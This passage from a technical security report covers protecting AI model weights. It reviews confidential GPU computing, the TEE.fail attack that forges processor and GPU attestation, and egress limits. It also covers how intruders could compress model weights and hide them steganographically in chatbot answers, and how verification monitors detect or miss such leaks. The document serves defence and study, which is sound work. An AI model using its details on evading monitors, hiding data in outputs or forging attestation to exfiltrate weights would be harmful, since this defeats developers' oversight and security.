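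5. The processor signs a separate statement about the software in the virtual machine.
6. If both statements pass, a key server sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights. In Nvidia's reference design for confidential virtual machines, the model's developer controls this key.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and leaves them in a "bounce buffer", a shared area of memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies them, decrypts them and starts work.

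The link between processor and GPU uses AES with a number that changes for every message, so identical data encrypts differently each time and the receiver rejects replayed messages. Nvidia's identity keys use 384-bit elliptic curves, so the rumoured weakness in P-256 would not affect them much.

The weights pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and the virtual machine also holds the session key. An attacker who can impersonate or read the virtual machine can therefore get the weights without breaking into the GPU.

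### Which parts are encrypted

Sources disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights are kept encrypted there. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, writes that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the GPU's cores stays unencrypted.

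Nvidia's documents support Tinfoil's account. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, does not encrypt its HBM. Nertney describes the GPU copying data into its internal memory, decrypting it and then processing it. Nvidia relies on the memory being in the same package as the GPU, where an ordinary interposer (a device placed between a chip and its memory to read or change the traffic) cannot reach it. The evidence for Blackwell, the next generation, is less direct. Release notes from Nvidia (2025) cover Hopper, the Blackwell B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the package, but mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000.

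The sources also conflict on whether Hopper encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nertney's 2023 paper implied that it does, but the 2025 update and the release notes both state that traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted when eight of them share a virtual machine. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the server's processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
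| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| High-bandwidth memory of the GPU | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, according to Tinfoil |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One or eight | Up to eight |

Unencrypted HBM is still fairly hard to attack. The firewall blocks software on the host, and a physical attacker would have to open the package and tap connections much finer than those on a plug-in memory module. Nvidia says confidential mode is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks". The unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs are more exposed because they leave the package, so Blackwell is the better choice for a developer worried about physical access.

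### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel Xeon 6 processor, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in low figures, but they give the configuration for each result, and some results are unflattering.

In confidential mode with well-configured software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its output speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. A smaller model on one GPU lost 34–39% with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is still being sent to the CPU, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the transfer to finish. Moving the transfer to a separate worker and applying related patches cut the loss to under 1% in a test with another model.

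Instructions are also slower. Each job that the processor sends to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because the channel that carries it is encrypted. In a test with another program, vLLM, the processor sent about 185 jobs for every step of text generation:

- 185 jobs × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds of delay per step
- time per step: 4.5 milliseconds normally, 6.8 in confidential mode

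Bundling the jobs together removes most of this delay. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost the same speed in both modes.

The slowdown is also smaller when answers are longer. The 229-billion-parameter model lost 14.4% of its speed when generating 256 tokens per request, but only 1.1% when generating 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

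Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its results for the newer B300 show losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 workloads, averaging 3.9%. Only two of the workloads reach 98%, but about 4% is still a small loss to accept for keeping a cloud company's administrators away from the weights.

Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange data at every step. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on the same server. With confidential mode on, a step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 (13% longer) for a 41-billion-parameter model, and 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 (11% longer) for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. At those rates, a 90-day run would take 10 to 12 days longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown on the first model rose to 24%, but 8-bit training was slower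 than 16-bit even with confidential mode off, so it may have been poorly tuned.

These tests say little about frontier training, which needs many servers. The full training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB, and a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory:

- 14,000 GB ÷ 183 GB ≈ 77 GPUs, or ten servers of eight

Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Nvidia's benchmark measured training across several servers, where the slowdown is likely to be larger. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads the GPU's memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Nvidia's 2025 release notes list this as incompatible with confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid report that it was still blocked in 2026. Data therefore has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another server's processor, and then to that server's GPU.

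Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between one GPU and the CPU. Training clusters commonly give each GPU a 400 Gbit/s (50 gigabytes per second) network card, so confidential mode could cut the speed between servers by up to four-fifths. The effect on the whole training run depends on how much of the traffic the cluster can send while the GPUs are computing.

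A standard called TDISP could remove this bottleneck by letting the GPU and the network card work directly with the confidential virtual machine. All the hardware involved must support TDISP, and that support was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. Nvidia is also enlarging the protected group to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single confidential domain with its Vera Rubin NVL72, according to its product page. This helps within a rack, but a frontier training run uses many racks.

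### The attack on server memory

Nvidia's stated goals for confidential mode include basic physical protection against interposers that could leak data from the PCIe link or DDR memory (the plug-in modules beside the processor). That goal depends on Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt the DDR memory. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that this encryption leaks information.

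The weakness is in how the processors use AES, not in AES itself. Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees only two encrypted blocks. Once the observer works out which block means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key. Secrets that a program handles in small pieces can leak this way.

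Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, for less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work. They also controlled the server's operating system, as a dishonest operator would. By watching for repeated blocks while Intel's attestation software signed a statement, they recovered the secret key used to prove that a processor is genuine. The machine had every security update, and Intel's system rated it fully trusted.

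With the processor's attestation key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine confidential machine running approved software. They also undermined GPU attestation by presenting a valid attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, together with a forged statement from the processor. This did not require breaking the GPU's encryption or extracting its key. Two applications, one a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's checks while running with no hardware protection.

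If a developer's key server accepted such a forgery, it would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. A cloud company or on-site customer usually already has the encrypted weights on its own disks, so it would need only the 32-byte key, which is too small for a cap on outgoing data to stop.

AMD's latest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine. It does not stop an interposer, which reads the traffic outside the processor. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in such a virtual machine.

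They also attacked Secret, a blockchain system in which every participating machine holds the same master key inside a trusted execution environment. Breaking one machine revealed the key for the whole network. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it encrypted every copy of its weights with one key and sent that key to every server. Separate keys would help only a little, because each would still decrypt a complete copy of the model.

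TEE.fail came shortly after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which target the older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that the move to DDR5 is critical because it lets attackers target the newest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel system that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

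| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Reads traffic | Redirects access to memory | Reads traffic |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel processors concerned | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |

The last row comes from Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Asad and Grunseid benchmarked a processor from the Xeon 6 family, so the low overheads they measured are for a protection that this attack can defeat.

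### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope

In its notice, Intel maintains its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. This leaves a gap in Nvidia's design. Nvidia classes an interposer on DDR memory as a basic attack that should fail, but Intel and AMD, whose processors encrypt this memory, do not promise to stop it.

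Chipmakers have a reasonable case for leaving physical security to the operator, because they designed these features for data centres and no processor can resist every attack by someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the technology separates whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. An operator who can attach an interposer undoes this separation.

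Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is mostly acceptable at a developer's own guarded site. An intruder would have to get past the guards and the two-person rule, open a server and fit a device, while also controlling the server's operating system. The more likely physical threats are a corrupt technician and a server tampered with before delivery. Confidential computing is still useful at such a site because most attackers come through the network, and it should prevent an intruder who takes over the host's operating system from reading the weights.

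However, the attacker can carry out the physical part of the attack somewhere else. They could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a confidential machine. A guarded site is exposed to this if its key server accepts any genuine Intel processor and the attacker can reach the key server over the network. The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors that it knows are in its own building.

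Because of the exclusion, cloud customers still have to trust the cloud company's technicians and physical security. Large cloud companies have strong reasons to protect both, since they could lose many customers after one proven theft. Confidential computing still protects against other tenants, remote hackers and administrators who never touch the hardware. It does much less if a government orders the company to cooperate, because the government can have a technician fit the interposer.

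The exclusion leaves out the main threat when the host is hostile, as it may be when a customer runs the model on its own premises or a state owns chips meant to enforce an AI agreement. Such a host can work undisturbed for months and needs only one success. RAND's experts estimated that criminal groups had at most a 20% chance of defeating physical hardware security, and that the most capable states had a 40–60% chance. TEE.fail suggests that these estimates are too low for today's confidential servers once an attacker has one in a laboratory. The comparison is inexact because the experts were considering an average company's hardware, which an attacker would first have to reach.

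Nvidia nonetheless markets confidential computing for sites that the model's owner does not control. In October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its models on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre. Nvidia's product page describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trusted boundary. That fairly describes the provider's software, but the provider still has physical access to the servers.

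### Repairs that developers can use now

The quickest fix is a list of approved machines. Each processor's attestation key has its own identity, so a key server can reject any processor not on the list, even if its signature is valid. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud data centre. A list stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought elsewhere, but not one with physical access to a listed machine, so it suits a guarded site and is almost useless against a hostile host.

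The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is a standard for controlling who gets the key to a model's weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the procedure. The server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. An attestation from the processor, and from the GPU if the developer requires one, ties this challenge to the running software and to a temporary key for that launch. The broker checks the signatures, certificates, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that launch can decrypt it.

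OPAQUE's public demonstration is much weaker evidence than this description suggests, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all of them shows that the program follows its own rules but provides no evidence about the hardware. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on a real H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in two commercial clouds.

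A stolen attestation key would defeat the standard even on real hardware, because the broker cannot tell a forged statement from a genuine one if both have valid signatures. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks. The standard also lets the developer withdraw access later, for example when a customer's contract ends, but this does not help if the customer has already copied the decrypted weights.

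Still, the manifest lets a developer with servers in ten countries apply consistent rules about which machines may access the weights, and change those rules quickly when somebody finds a flaw.

### Repairs that need new designs

Binding the GPU to its host would stop the borrowed-GPU attack. At present, a GPU's attestation can show that a genuine GPU exists without showing that it is attached to the computer requesting the key. A random challenge does not solve this, because the attacker can forward the challenge to the distant GPU and return its fresh answer. If the GPU's signed statement also identified the processor at the other end of its encrypted link, the verifier could detect a mismatch.

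But an attacker could attach a real GPU to the processor whose key was stolen, and then the two statements would match. Binding would therefore raise the cost of the attack from the price of an interposer to the price of a complete GPU server. This would deter a hobbyist but not a cloud operator, which has thousands of these servers.

Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024 for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, takes a more thorough approach by removing the host processor from the components that the developer has to trust. The developer encrypts the model for the accelerator itself, and the host only passes along data that it cannot read. The accelerator also has to verify the programs it receives, because otherwise a hostile host could send one that copies the weights out. Ascend-CC therefore protects these programs as well as the weights. The researchers reported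 little slowdown when running Llama models.

A stolen Intel or AMD key would be useless against such a system. The SL5 draft standard calls for an accelerator of this kind. Of the chip changes discussed here, this one looks the most valuable, because it removes the component that researchers have broken. However, it moves all the trust to the accelerator. A flaw in the accelerator's firmware or a way to extract its identity key would be as damaging as TEE.fail, and the weights would still be readable in its memory unless the manufacturer encrypted that too. For training, the accelerator would also have to encrypt its checkpoints and its traffic with thousands of other accelerators.

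Chipmakers could also repair the memory encryption. The processor can mix in a counter that changes with every write, so that identical data no longer produces identical encrypted blocks. This would defeat the method behind WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only reading it, so the processor also needs a tag on each block to detect changes. An attacker could still put back an old block with its old counter and tag. The processor can detect this by arranging the counters in a tree of checks and keeping the top of the tree inside the chip.

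Intel used stronger memory encryption in the first version of SGX, for personal computers, and gave it up when it expanded the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, and each check in the tree covers eight items below it:

- extra storage: 16 ÷ 64 = 25%
- 512 megabytes = 2²³ blocks, which need a tree of 8 levels
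- 1 terabyte = 2³⁴ blocks, which need a tree of 12 levels

In the worst case, one read from memory could require a dozen more. Processors can avoid most of these by keeping recently used counters on the chip, and using 25% more memory might be acceptable on servers that handle frontier weights. Chuang and colleagues think the problem needs more research. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so any fix will require new processors. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin protects memory across the rack, but buyers should ask whether its encryption is deterministic and whether it detects old data.

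### Sealing the whole machine

None of these repairs prevents an attacker from opening the hardware. The proposed secure weight module is meant to prevent this, and would protect a whole model the way a hardware security module protects keys. The readable weights would exist only inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would accept inputs and return outputs but have no command for exporting the weights. If somebody tried to cut or drill through the enclosure's walls, sensors in the walls would erase the keys.

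The difficulty is size. Unlike an ordinary hardware security module, a secure weight module has to run the model, so the accelerators must be inside. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter on B200s, which drew up to 960 watts each in Asad and Grunseid's training tests:

- 2,000 GB ÷ 183 GB ≈ 11 GPUs
- 11 × 960 watts ≈ 10.6 kilowatts of heat

The enclosure would have to let out as much heat as several domestic ovens produce, through walls with no opening large enough for a probe. Liquid cooling could carry the heat away, but every pipe and cable would pass through a gap that the sensors have to cover. A technician also could not replace a failed GPU without breaking the seal, so the operator would need spare modules and a trusted workshop to rebuild the faulty ones.

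These are engineering problems, and a module that only serves a finished model is much easier to build than a sealed training cluster. The module would be most useful to developers that want to place a valuable model on a customer's premises, where current confidential computing is weakest. Until such a module exists, a developer that cannot trust the host should assume the host can eventually obtain the weights and send only models it could accept losing.

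## Experiments on slowing and detecting theft over the network

A developer that secures its building must still defend against thieves who break in through the network. Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data makes them take longer to steal. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much a thief can shorten that delay by compressing the weights or hiding them in the model's ordinary answers, and have studied how a defender can respond.

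### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network. This is true whether the thief used an unknown software flaw, a stolen password or a bribed administrator. Unlike most defences, a limit on outgoing data still works when an attacker finds a way in that nobody anticipated, as long as all outgoing data passes through the limited link and the attacker cannot raise the limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for the idea in 2024. The most extreme version of the proposal caps the total amount that the servers ever upload.

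How large a model fits in a given amount of data depends on the number of bits used per parameter. At 16 bits, 10 GB holds 5 billion parameters. At 1.15 bits, which one experiment reached with a small model, it would hold about 70 billion.

A site that serves customers has to keep sending data, so in practice the limit is usually a rate. The time a theft takes is then:

theft time = (size of the weights × compression ratio) ÷ (daily traffic that reaches the thief × share of it that can carry hidden data)

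The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. The thief controls this ratio, and the defender has some influence over both terms in the denominator.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an intruder already controls a server with readable weights but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so everything that leaves has to look like a normal answer. The intruder therefore uses steganography, which means hiding one message inside another, to send pieces of the weights in answers to accounts it controls.

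Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a copy damaged by compression and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25%.

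| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits, a size reduction that the paper rounds up to 16-fold. Repairing it took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model needed. The same training on random weights produced a score of 25.6, no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

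The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost about half its advantage over guessing, though it received only 50 million tokens of repair training. At about 3 bits an existing compression method did as well as the one tailored to theft, so the tailoring helped mainly when compression was extreme.

The paper also suggests that a thief could shrink Llama-3-70B 160-fold. That figure depends on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model could still answer questions. A multiple-choice test is also a poor guide to performance on the long tasks that make a frontier model worth stealing, because small errors accumulate over such tasks. But a defender should still plan for something like the 14-fold result, because a thief can spend months repairing the compressed model. On a 10 Mbit/s link, compression on that scale would cut the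 time to copy a trillion-parameter model from 18.5 days to 32 hours.

Brown and colleagues then estimated theft times for a model about the size attributed to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the thief could run up to 200,000 accounts, hide data in up to a tenth of each answer, and compress the weights 32-fold, slightly further than in their Qwen2 tests. With the values most favourable to the thief, their formula gives these times:

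| What an average account receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression shortens every theft by the same factor, but the type of output affects the time a theft takes even more. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from the systems that generate speech and images, so that the link out of the weight servers needs to carry only text.

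The study also assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. For the text-only service, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is then:

- uncompressed: 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%
- compressed: 0.999¹⁸⁸ ≈ 83%

With a 1% daily chance of detection, the second figure would fall to about 15%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, so these probabilities mostly show the value of good monitoring once a limit has slowed the theft.

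### Making stolen weights harder to use

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. One was to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, which raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. Another was an earlier proposal to rearrange the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They concluded that a capable attacker could undo the rearrangement, and that the scheme is not enough by itself.

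The third defence, a forensic watermark, encodes a 128-bit record of when and where the copy was in use through tiny changes to the weights. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Brown and colleagues recovered the whole record after further training on 1.2 million tokens. If a stolen model turned up, the watermark could prove its origin and help investigators find the server it leaked from.

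The mark is less certain to survive a real theft. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Their compression method discards most of the information in each weight and then retrains the model on up to 1 billion tokens, which is far harsher than the treatment the watermark survived. And if a state used the stolen model only in its own laboratories, no one else could check it for the mark.

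### Checking answers on a second server

A site can limit the text it sends but cannot stop sending text altogether. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to reduce how much hidden data that text can carry.

The definition of security is based on a game, as is common in cryptography for encryption. A referee picks a random string of *n* bits to represent the weights and gives it to the thief's program on the server. The program writes an answer, which a checker inspects before it reaches an accomplice outside. The accomplice then tries to reconstruct the string from the answer. The thief loses if the checker rejects the answer or the accomplice gets even one bit wrong. The checker may reject honest answers only rarely.

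Suppose the checker would accept only *K* different answers. An accepted answer can then tell the accomplice only which of the *K* it is, so:

thief's chance of winning ≤ *K* ÷ 2ⁿ

With 1,024 acceptable answers and a 20-bit string, the thief's chance of winning is at most 1 in 1,024. The defender must make *K*, the number of acceptable answers, as small as possible without rejecting honest ones.

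A language model can answer the same question in countless ways because its choices depend on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In the method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the server adds a random number to the score of each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "blue" scores 2.0 and "grey" scores 1.5, and the seed produces 0.1 for "blue" and 0.9 for "grey". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the server picks "grey". Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should also get "grey".

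GPUs add numbers in varying orders, so their rounding errors differ slightly. When two totals almost tie, two uncompromised servers may pick different tokens. More than one answer must then be accepted, and the thief can hide data in the choice between them. Rinberg and colleagues found that this variation affected only about 2% of tokens.

Their system has four steps:

1. The gateway records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
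2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of these records and runs a trusted copy of the model on them. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the answer one token at a time.
3. The server scores each token by how likely honest rounding errors were to produce it with that seed. A token with a low score counts as "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few candidates, and as "dangerous" if the model did not.
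4. If the scores look wrong, the developer can slow down an account, isolate a machine, or hold an answer back and generate it again.

Random sampling reduces the number of answers that need scoring. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99), though the scoring method must still be able to detect it. The same method appears in *DiFR*, a companion paper on the more general problem of how providers and their customers can confirm that a model ran correctly.

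Rinberg and colleagues tested the system on two Llama and two Qwen models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they report that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. They apply this to a 1 TB model:

- without verification: 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB per day = 1 day
- with verification: 1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days

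The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. The figure must be in gigabytes, because the first theft would otherwise take eight days instead of one. One of the paper's graphs also assumes 1 TB of text per day, and Rinberg and colleagues give roughly the same amount in a summary of their work.

A second, more important inconsistency is in the false-positive rate. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The paper has no table of results to settle this, but the axes of its graphs are in per cent, which makes 0.01% the more likely reading. In an honest answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% at a rate of 0.01% and over 99% at a rate of 1%.

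The 200-fold slowdown is also a generous figure, because it compares the system with a thief who can send any token, even gibberish. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief writing plausible English can hide about 5 bits per word, or roughly 4 bits per token. Later tests found that with verification a thief can still hide around 0.1 bits per token, so a careful thief would be slowed by a factor closer to 40.

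The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot control the verification server, change the records, predict which answers the server will check, or choose the seeds. The scheme does not cover leaks through the timing of messages. Some developers speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the answer, and the verification server would have to reproduce that process too.

A small, slow verification server is easier to protect than a large fleet of machines tuned for speed. It also detects ordinary bugs, because a faulty inference server produces unexpected tokens just as a compromised one does. A developer therefore has a reason to run one even if it doubts that anyone is hiding weights in the model's answers.

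### What later tests found

Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, repeated the measurement on six models. The slowdown was 146- to 254-fold with ordinary prompts, but only 60- to 118-fold when the attacker chose the prompts. For Qwen3-30B, the model in the original headline result, it fell from 146-fold to 60-fold. Kezins recommends adjusting the checker's tolerance to the model's uncertainty at each token instead of setting it once on ordinary traffic.

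The table combines these results with the compression study for the 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of daily traffic. The last column is for a thief whose accounts receive 0.2% of all answers, the most that Brown and colleagues thought plausible without attracting suspicion.

| | All answers reach the thief | All answers, weights compressed 14-fold | 0.2% of answers, weights compressed 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
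| No verification | 1 day | 1.7 hours | 36 days |
| 200-fold slowdown | 200 days | 14 days | 20 years |
| 60-fold slowdown | 60 days | 4 days | 6 years |

The middle column is worrying for a defender, since a company might well take longer than four days to notice a skilled intruder. But that scenario requires the thief to receive every answer the service sends. Checking customers' identities limits how many answers one thief can collect, so it protects the weights more than it might seem to. The figures also assume 16-bit weights. If the developer already stores them at 8 bits, the thief gains only about 7-fold from compression.

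Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. This is difficult because honest servers also produce odd tokens, and a patient thief can spread the theft over so many answers that none looks unusual. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) solves part of this problem with a method that resembles betting.

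The monitor starts with one unit of evidence and updates it after every answer:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a token that differs from the expected one where the choice was not close, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens on honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the answer. Take *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5. A mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is:

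0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

So honest traffic does not make the evidence grow on average. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance of the evidence ever reaching 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The monitor raises the alarm at 200, and there is another 0.5% for the risk that the estimate of *q* is too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The system runs seven such bets, each with a different definition of a close choice, and averages them.

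Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. Against an attacker who did not know the seeds, it raised the alarm in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never did so on honest traffic. They also tried the older scoring rule from Rinberg and colleagues as a simple alarm that went off at the first dangerous token, a use Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. It went off in at least 98% of the honest streams and missed the same attacker completely, which shows why a developer cannot use the rule as an alarm without changing it. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, the roughly 70,000 tokens in 250 answers would produce about seven false alarms.

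An attacker who knew the seeds did better. On one model the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. The second model's honest answers varied more, which made the leak harder to detect. It is therefore worth some effort to keep the seeds out of reach of the software that picks tokens. The 1% guarantee assumes that the prompts, hardware and software have not changed since the developer measured *q*, so a software update or a new kind of customer could invalidate it. The simulated streams all came from reshuffling one set of 250 answers per setting, so a trial on months of real traffic would be much stronger evidence.

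At 0.03 bits per token, copying an uncompressed 1 TB model would take almost three years even if every answer went to the thief, assuming four bytes of text per token. A 256-bit encryption key is another matter:

- 256 bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token ≈ 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each

The keys that decrypt checkpoints are so small that no realistic limit on outgoing text can protect them. They should therefore stay off the serving machines, in a hardware security module that never releases its master key.

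### Sending less, so that the limit can be lower

A defender can also use compression, which Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues examined in a study published in April 2026. Language models predict text well, and predictable text can be encoded in few bits. If the sender and receiver run the same small model, the sender has to transmit only what the model fails to predict.

On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, gzip, a common compression program, reduced the answers to 77% of their size as stored tokens. A 7-billion-parameter language model reduced them to 18%. Small add-ons trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, lowered this to 9%, or 10% when software had to pick the topic from the prompt. If all 1,000 GB of daily traffic shrank to 10%, the site could set its limit at 100 GB, and stealing 1 TB of weights would take at least ten days instead of one. This minimum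 holds whatever the thief does to the answers, because the limit counts bits after compression. A thief who filled the answers with random-looking data would reach the limit quickly, and customers would notice.

Asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly before compressing it reduced the answer to between 3% and 4% of its original size on competition mathematics problems. In the most extreme method, a weak model outside the protected area drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model inside works out what the questions will be and sends back only ten bits, one for each answer, which the weak model uses to revise its draft. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this with two Anthropic models, Haiku (weak) and Opus (strong). Depending on the test, the method corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model could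 get right.

Opus's answers account for only part of the improvement. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected nearly as many mistakes on most of the tests, and more on one set of competition problems. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it would not have in normal use. The ten-bit method is an interesting demonstration, but ordinary lossless compression looks much closer to something a developer could use.

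Compressing answers this way requires both ends to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and the rounding differences that complicate verification can make a compressed answer unreadable. The extra computation also costs money. For systems without public customers, Thiergart and colleagues suggest simpler ways to send less data in their SL5 draft, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave or sending out only summaries of results. A strong model could also send out only the plan of an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out.

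### Training at more than one site

Egress limits work because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. Training one model at several sites creates legitimate traffic as large as the weights, because the sites have to combine the gradients each one calculates, which contain one number per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, the weights and one gradient exchange are each 2 TB, and a full checkpoint is 14 TB.

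Suppose the sites train in steps of 15 seconds and exchange gradients after each step:

- 2 TB ÷ 15 seconds ≈ 133 gigabytes per second, or about 1.1 terabits per second
- time for one exchange at 10 Mbit/s: eighteen and a half days

A thief could steal the entire model in 15 seconds over a link fast enough for the first figure. Over the slower link, a 90-day run would have time for only four exchanges. Compressing the gradients helps, but the thief can also compress the weights, so the developer gains an advantage only to the extent that gradients compress better than weights.

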